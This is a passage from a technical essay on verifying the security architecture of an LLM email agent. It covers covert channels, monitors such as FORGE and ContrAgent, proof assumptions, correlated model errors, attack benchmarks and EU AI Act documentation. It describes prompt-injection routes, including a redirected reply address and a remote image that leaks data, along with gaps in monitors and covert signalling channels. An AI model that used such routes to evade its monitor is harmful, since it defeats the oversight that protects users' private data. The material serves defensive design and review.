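p² + ρp(1 − p).

With p = 0.1, the probability that both copies miss is 0.01 if the misses are independent (ρ = 0), 0.055 if ρ = 0.5, and 0.1 if the copies always fail together (ρ = 1). In the last case, the Reviewer adds nothing. A specification that requires two components to agree may therefore add little protection if both components use the same model.

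An architecture description language can state a different kind of rule for this:

```
rule DISTINCT:
  for every learned component x that reviews component y:
    x and y are not built on the same base model
```

A tool can check this rule from the design file if the file records which model each component uses. The rule makes shared mistakes less likely but can't prevent them all, because different companies train their models on much of the same public text. So the developers still have to measure how often both components fail on the same cases.

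### Removing, declaring or bounding a channel

Kemmerer recommends measuring a channel's capacity before deciding whether to block it, add noise or ignore it. When he and others applied the matrix to a secure network device, the fastest channel they found could carry 5,000 bits per second, and a typical one could carry 20. They then redesigned the device to block or slow these channels.

Removal is the best choice where it costs little, and most of the mail assistant's channels are cheap to remove.

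| Shared resource | What to do |
|---|---|
| retry counter | remove it: the Planner writes three plans in advance |
| error messages | remove them from the Planner's context |
| rate limit | give the Planner and the Reader separate limits |
| prompt cache | use a cache that no other customer shares |
| logs | declare them, with an arrow to the support staff |
| model weights | declare any training on the assistant's data, and apply DISTINCT |

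The company needs its logs, so the specification should include them as a component. The conservative rule gives the logs the most restrictive label of any data written to them, so support staff must be entitled to see private mail to read them. If that is unacceptable, the components must log less. Declaring a channel changes the policy, so it needs new approval.

A channel that the designer can neither remove nor accept as it stands needs a limit on its capacity. Kemmerer calculates this for a program that signals by how long it keeps the processor. If switching between programs takes time T and the clock's smallest unit is r, a signal of k bits can take up to 2ᵏ units, so the rate is at least

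k / (T + 2ᵏr) bits per second.

With T at one millisecond and r at one microsecond, this rate is highest at k = 8, at about 6,369 bits per second. Making the clock a thousand times coarser changes the best k to 2 and lowers the rate to 400 bits per second, a reduction by a factor of only about 16. Adding noise may also achieve less than a designer hopes, because a suitable code can compensate for it, according to the recollection on Multicians.

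Recipients can see when the mail assistant's messages arrive, and nobody can remove this flow. The Monitor could release messages only on the quarter hour and discard any that it hasn't released within an hour of the request. This would delay messages by up to fifteen minutes, but the timing of a sent message would have at most four possible values, or two bits. The recipient may also notice a discarded message, which is a fifth outcome, so the designer has to count it too.

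## Checking a running agent against its specification

Once the mail assistant's specification is complete, a reviewer has to determine whether the deployed program obeys it. It makes sense to start with the connections in the code, then examine the Monitor, the conditions that the proofs rely on, and the language models. Tests come last because they reveal more when they target weaknesses found in the earlier steps.

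### Comparing declared and actual connections

Diagrams of existing software are "almost always inaccurate" as descriptions of the source code, according to *Software Reflexion Models* (Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan, 1995). In the paper's method for finding the differences, a tool extracts the connections from the code, and an engineer assigns each piece of code to a box in the diagram. The tool then compares the connections between boxes with the arrows in the diagram.

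Suppose a reviewer does this for the mail assistant's seven original components. The specification declares nine flows, the tool finds ten, and eight appear in both.

| Result | Number | Flows |
|---|---|---|
| declared and found | 8 | all the declared flows except User → Monitor |
| found but not declared | 10 − 8 = 2 | Monitor → Planner, Inbox → Sender |
| declared but not found | 9 − 8 = 1 | User → Monitor |

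The flow from the Monitor to the Planner, which carries error messages about failed plans, breaks the rule PLANNER. The flow from the Inbox to the Sender breaks the rule SENDER. It comes from a convenience feature in which the Sender takes the reply address directly from the original message when the assistant answers an email. This lets a stranger redirect a reply that the Monitor has already approved.

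The missing flow is just as serious. The User was supposed to give the Monitor a list of permitted recipients, but a programmer had the Planner include the list in its plan. The Monitor therefore checks the Planner's choice of recipient against a list that the Planner wrote. This violates none of the existing rules, because they only forbid connections. The specification also needs a rule requiring the connection from User to Monitor.

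For an agent, the tool must treat any text that the code adds to a model's context as a connection, even if no function call links the two components. A reviewer should both read the code, which reveals connections that rarely run, and record live runs, which reveals connections that depend on settings, such as tools loaded at startup. An engineer can begin with a rough map and cover only part of a system, as Murphy (1996) notes in *The Software Reflexion Model Technique*. Everything that touches the Sender would be a good first part.

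A match shows only that the connection exists. The Monitor is allowed to send questions to the Reader, but the code could put private records in those questions.

### Three requirements on the Monitor

The written rules take effect only if the Monitor enforces them. A 1972 US Air Force report by a panel named after James Anderson calls a component that controls every access a reference monitor. Boettcher and colleagues quote three requirements the report sets for a reference monitor: nobody may be able to tamper with it, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely.

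The mail assistant's reply feature fails the second requirement. Every message still passes the Monitor, but the Monitor doesn't see the address that the Sender finally uses. For the first requirement, the reviewer should find out who can edit the rules, restart the Monitor with different ones or replace its code. Developers can easily break the third requirement if they try to improve the Monitor by having a language model judge whether a message looks suspicious. Letting the model add refusals is reasonable, but if it can also grant permission, nobody can analyse the Monitor completely.

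Real systems also accumulate exceptions. KSOS, an early secure operating system, had to exempt support programs such as printer queues and backup tools from its monitor. According to the Anderson report, exempt programs become part of the security mechanism and need the same protection and assurance. In the mail assistant, these would include a script that resends failed messages without going through the Monitor.

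### Deriving a refusal from recorded events

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present FORGE, a monitor whose rules are written in the database language Datalog. A Datalog rule of the form `H :- A, B` means that H holds if A and B both hold. Adapted to the mail assistant, their main example looks like this:

```
Untrusted(e) :- FromInbox(e).
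Untrusted(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Untrusted(d).
Private(e)   :- FromStore(e).
Private(e)   :- DependsOn(e, d), Private(d).
Deny(a)      :- Send(a), Untrusted(a), Private(a).
```

Code inserted around model calls and tool calls records each message, call and result as an event, with links to the events it may depend on. A model's output depends on everything in its context, as under the conservative rule for labels. Suppose the Reader summarises message m as x, and the assistant tries to send x together with a private record r. The send is event s, and the recorded facts are

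FromInbox(m), FromStore(r), Send(s), DependsOn(x, m), DependsOn(s, x), DependsOn(s, r).

From these, the monitor derives:

1. Untrusted(m), then Untrusted(x), then Untrusted(s);
2. Private(r), then Private(s);
3. Deny(s).

If the monitor derives Deny, it blocks the message before it is sent. The derivation always ends because rules of this kind only add facts about a finite set of events. A rule can also derive Allow, but Deny takes priority. If the monitor derives neither, it applies a default, which for the mail assistant should be to refuse.

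The guarantee holds only if the monitor intercepts every relevant action before it takes effect and the recorded facts are accurate. FORGE, for example, doesn't intercept data that a program writes directly to a network socket. Datalog treats any fact it can't derive as false, so if the link from s to x is missing, the message looks harmless.

Extra links can lead to more blocking under a rule like the one above, which is why Palumbo and colleagues describe them as conservative. But one of their own policies lets an agent query a US drug database only if its request depends on an earlier approval, so a false link to an approval could permit a query nobody had approved. The reviewer should therefore check for missing links in rules that deny and for false links in rules that allow.

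The drug-database test covered three questions, with five trials of each. Agents made 40 unauthorised queries in the 15 trials without the monitor and none in the 15 with it, and the monitored agents still answered correctly every time. Palumbo and colleagues also tried two sets of rules on AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark, with GPT-4o. In every row below, the agent also used a simple defence that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results.

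| Additional protection | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without attacks |
|---|---|---|
| none | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| a model preselects the permitted tools | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| FORGE with the FIDES rules | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| FORGE with rules on the origin of each argument | 0.9% | 62.5% |

The rules in the last row can permit an action after the agent has read untrusted text if the user asked for its effect and its target comes from an acceptable source. They nearly doubled the number of completed tasks compared with the FIDES rules, with little loss of security. The benchmark counted some calls that FORGE had blocked as successful attacks. Without these, the attack success rates were 0.3% for the FIDES rules and 0.2% for the others. The remaining attacks changed only the agent's final answer, which FORGE did not check in this setup. The mail assistant has the same gap in its arrow from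 Monitor to User.

The check is fast. With 32 agents running at once, the median check took 0.19 milliseconds measured at the monitor and 0.72 milliseconds measured at the agent. Whole tasks slow down more, partly because agents retry after a refusal. On AgentDojo, runs averaged 7.70 seconds with FORGE's rules about origin and 5.93 seconds without FORGE.

An error in translating the written policy into rules can undermine these checks before the agent starts. FORGE can use a language model to translate the policy into Datalog, but there is no formal guarantee that the translation is correct. Someone has to check that every requirement has a rule and that every rule is based on a requirement.

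### What a separation kernel adds

As with Agenra, a monitor that runs as ordinary code inside the agent's own process is only as safe as that process. A separation kernel addresses this at the operating system level, beneath the process. It is an operating system core whose sole job is to keep programs in isolated partitions and provide only the channels the policy lists.

On such a kernel, the Reader's surrounding code would run in a partition with no network access, a channel from the Inbox, and one channel in each direction to the Monitor. Even a program that took over this partition could not reach the Sender. The kernel enforces this with the processor's memory protection, regardless of what the Reader does. Boettcher and colleagues put the kernel's size at a few thousand lines, which makes the Anderson report's third requirement realistic. The Monitor is still necessary because the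 kernel can't determine whether a particular email should go out.

Their assurance argument has four parts:

1. each trusted component, such as the Monitor, enforces its own rules;
2. those rules together achieve the policy of the whole system;
3. each mechanism for sharing hardware keeps its users apart;
4. those mechanisms together provide exactly the channels in the diagram.

FORGE and similar monitors mostly concern the first two parts. An agent that runs in one ordinary process provides very little support for the last two.

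Partitions can still signal to each other through shared hardware. One program can empty the processor's cache to send a 1 or leave it alone to send a 0, and the next program can read the bit by measuring how fast memory responds. Running the partitions on a fixed timetable stops a program from signaling by choosing when to give up the processor, but it can reduce performance. Language models usually run on graphics processors or on another company's servers, and a kernel on the agent's own machine can't partition those. For a rented model, the reviewer has to rely on the provider's isolation and what the contract says about it.

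### What the proofs assume about the deployment

Dongol lists seven assumptions that a real system must satisfy before his theorems about prompt injection apply to it. These assumptions are also a good checklist for other proofs of this kind.

| Assumption | What must be true | How the mail assistant could fail |
|---|---|---|
| trusted execution | trusted code runs the plan, and the model can't skip or change steps | the Planner's model also decides when a step is finished |
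| complete mediation | the model reaches tools and untrusted sources only through the monitor, one request at a time | someone adds a web browser that the Monitor doesn't control |
| mediated reads | untrusted text enters a context only after the monitor allows the read | the Reader loads new mail as soon as it arrives |
| silent denials | a refusal has no effect that the attacker can see | a refused reply triggers an automatic "could not send" message |
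| limited observation | the attacker can't see the monitor's state or the agent's internal steps | showing a summary to the User loads an image from the stranger's server |
| fresh sessions | a new session removes everything the model kept from untrusted text | a memory feature brings back old summaries |
| trusted channels | the attacker can't write to sources that the plan treats as trusted | the Store adds contacts automatically from incoming mail |

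The mail assistant's design doesn't determine whether reads are mediated. The Inbox has a direct arrow to the Reader, so messages never pass through the Monitor. The code around the Reader can still satisfy the assumption if it loads messages only when a question from the Monitor requires them. The specification would have to state this rule, but no new arrow is needed.

Complete mediation also affects speed. Many agents issue several tool calls at once, but Dongol's monitor checks one request at a time. A program that runs calls in parallel must therefore put them in order before they reach the monitor. Otherwise, two calls might each pass a check that only one of them should pass.

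Each row needs its own evidence. The reviewer can read the code to see when the Reader loads mail, but has to open a summary containing a remote image to see whether the mail program fetches the image. If a row fails, the theorem may still be correct, but it no longer applies to this assistant.

### Contracts for components nobody can verify

Nobody can prove that the Reader's summaries are true or that the Planner understands every request. Assume-guarantee contracts, which AGREE uses for aircraft software, at least make explicit what the rest of the system expects from such a component. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, define a contract in terms of sets of behaviours. If A is the assumption, G is the guarantee and M is everything the component might do, the component meets the contract when

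M ⊆ G ∪ Ā,

where Ā is the set of behaviours in which the assumption fails. A component therefore owes nothing when its assumption is false. This makes "the email contains no hidden instructions" a poor assumption for the Reader, because it would excuse the Reader in exactly the cases that worry us.

For a language model, nobody can compute the set M. ContrAgent, built by Xiao and colleagues, checks the one behaviour that occurs. In their example, an agent must obtain approval before issuing a refund, and no refund may exceed $42. If an agent with approval proposes a $50 refund, ContrAgent rejects the call before it runs. The contracts use temporal logic, which has operators for "always", "next", "eventually" and "until", so they can also require a later action. For example, the mail assistant's contract could be "after every refused message, the User eventually gets a notice". An unfinished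 run can't break this contract because the notice may still come, so ContrAgent checks it again when the session ends. FORGE's Datalog rules can require an earlier event but not a later one.

On SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service procedures, an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash blocked 32% of forbidden tasks when it had no written procedure and 98% under ContrAgent. It completed about 90% of the permitted tasks either way. With the procedure in its prompt, the agent blocked 94% of forbidden tasks but completed only 64% of permitted ones. When a weaker model was used, the agent blocked 45% of forbidden tasks with the prompt and 98% with ContrAgent. ContrAgent grew out of Sponsio Labs' software, and two of its three authors are affiliated with Sponsio Labs, so an independent test would be useful.

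Prompt injection was harder for the contracts to stop. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded AgentDojo runs from 22 models, and the share of successful attacks fell from 18.0% to 5.3%. Most of the missed attacks made no malicious tool call, for example because they only changed the agent's answer. The rest made tool calls with arguments that were legitimate in themselves. The contracts also relied on the benchmark's record of which targets were legitimate for each task, which a deployed agent doesn't have. A second version reduced the share to 1.7%, but its rules came from the same attacks it was tested on.

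A run-time contract turns a claim about the model into a rule for the code around it. This works for the number of refunds an agent issues, but not for whether a summary is true, because no simple test of the text can determine that.

### Combining failure rates

A guarantee that can't be certain might still have a probability. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue for probabilistic guarantees, using a care robot as their example. One layer checks the robot's plan against the user's intent and policies, another checks that the robot is certified for its surroundings, and a third controls its movements. They argue that no single layer can do all of this because the necessary information becomes available at different times. The point about timing is sound, but the claim that three layers are necessary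 is partly true by definition, because they count a single component that makes the three checks in sequence as a hidden three-layer design.

Their example assumes that the layers do their jobs with probabilities 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. If failures are independent, all three layers work with probability

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.92 ≈ 0.787.

Whether or not the layers fail independently, the probability that at least one fails is at most 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.23, so the system is safe with probability at least 0.77. If the failures overlap as much as possible, the probability of safety rises to 0.90, the success rate of the weakest layer. Correlation between failures therefore helps when every layer has to work, because overlapping failures affect fewer runs.

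Backup checks behave in the opposite way. Suppose three reviewers look for false summaries, each misses 10% of them, and a single alarm stops the message.

| | Failures independent | Failures coincide as far as possible |
|---|---|---|
| all three layers must work: chance that they do | 0.787 | 0.90 |
| one of three reviewers is enough: chance that all miss | 0.001 | 0.1 |

A designer who knows only each reviewer's failure rate cannot prove that their combined failure rate is below 0.1, because multiplying the rates to get a lower figure assumes that the reviewers fail independently.

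Language models don't meet that assumption well. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. In the HELM results, the two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

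Bensalem and colleagues discuss shared failures, but one of their formulas goes wrong in exactly this case. They write Fᵢ for the failure of layer i and give a lower bound on the chance of safety:

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2 + P(F₁ and F₂) + P(F₁ and F₃) + P(F₂ and F₃).

Suppose all three layers use the same model and always fail together, 10% of the time. The formula gives 0.7 + 0.3 = 1, which would mean the system never fails. This is wrong because the formula adds back three overlaps without subtracting the case in which all three layers fail. Adding back only two of the three overlaps gives a valid lower bound, which here equals the correct value, 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9.

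These figures also depend on the inputs. Bensalem and colleagues cite a test in which language models failed to recognise 12.24% of requests outside their permitted domain, but 70.72% when the requests were disguised. With such a model as the middle layer, the guaranteed chance of safety under attack would fall to about 0.95 + 0.29 + 0.92 − 2 = 0.16. A rate measured on ordinary email is therefore a poor guide to safety when a stranger can choose the worst possible email. Probabilities are useful for accidental errors, such as a misread date, but the rules that stop attackers should not depend on them. Developers also have to measure the rates again whenever they replace the model.

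### What tests can establish

A benchmark of known attacks measures only how often those attacks succeed, and a small test gives only a rough estimate of that rate. In one of FORGE's tests, none of five attacks succeeded. This result is compatible with a true success rate as high as 45%, since five attacks would then all fail with probability (1 − 0.45)⁵, or about 5%. With no successes in 949 independent attempts, the highest compatible rate by the same calculation is about 0.3%.

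The main problem with testing is that attackers don't choose at random from a benchmark, and more attempts don't solve it. Dongol cites work by Milad Nasr and others in which attacks adapted to twelve recent defences got past them. A proof covers every attack that its model allows, including ones nobody has thought of. But the proof may not hold for the deployed system, and testing is the way to find out.

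The reviewer should therefore test the assumptions. For the mail assistant, the reviewer could try to call the Sender from the Reader's process, send a summary that loads a remote image, and start a new session to check whether the Reader retains anything from the last one. Dongol's examples of leaking agents can also be used as tests, since each includes a specific attack.

Another test follows the definition of noninterference. The reviewer runs two copies of the assistant with the same emails and random numbers, but in one copy changes a private record that no rule allows the assistant to release. If a stranger receives something different from the two copies, the reviewer has found a leak. If not, the test has ruled out a leak only for that pair of records and that set of emails. If the provider of a rented model doesn't let customers fix the random numbers, the reviewer has to run each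 copy many times and compare how often the stranger receives each output.

Many benchmarks check only the final result, so a run can pass even if the agent broke rules along the way. Xiao and colleagues applied contracts to recorded customer-service runs of Claude 3.7 on τ²-bench. Depending on the domain, the model had completed between 25% and 60% of tasks in all four attempts, but it broke a rule in at least one attempt at every one of those tasks.

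### Technical documentation under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to describe their system architecture in technical documentation. Under Annex IV, this description must explain "how software components build on or feed into each other". The documentation must also cover interactions with outside hardware and software, the use of pre-trained models, design choices and the assumptions behind them, human oversight, testing and cybersecurity.

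The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. An assistant that summarises one person's mail would probably not be high-risk, but the same design could be if an employer used it to sort job applications.

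A formal description would more than satisfy Annex IV's requirement about components, since the annex doesn't require a formal notation or a list of forbidden flows. The table of control relations would help document human oversight, and the checklist of deployment assumptions would help with cybersecurity. None of these would explain the designers' choices or cover the quality of the training data, the system's accuracy or its risks to people. Regulators would also need a version in ordinary language.

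The Act requires providers to keep this documentation up to date. For the architecture, they could do this with little effort by repeating the comparison of declared and actual connections before every release.
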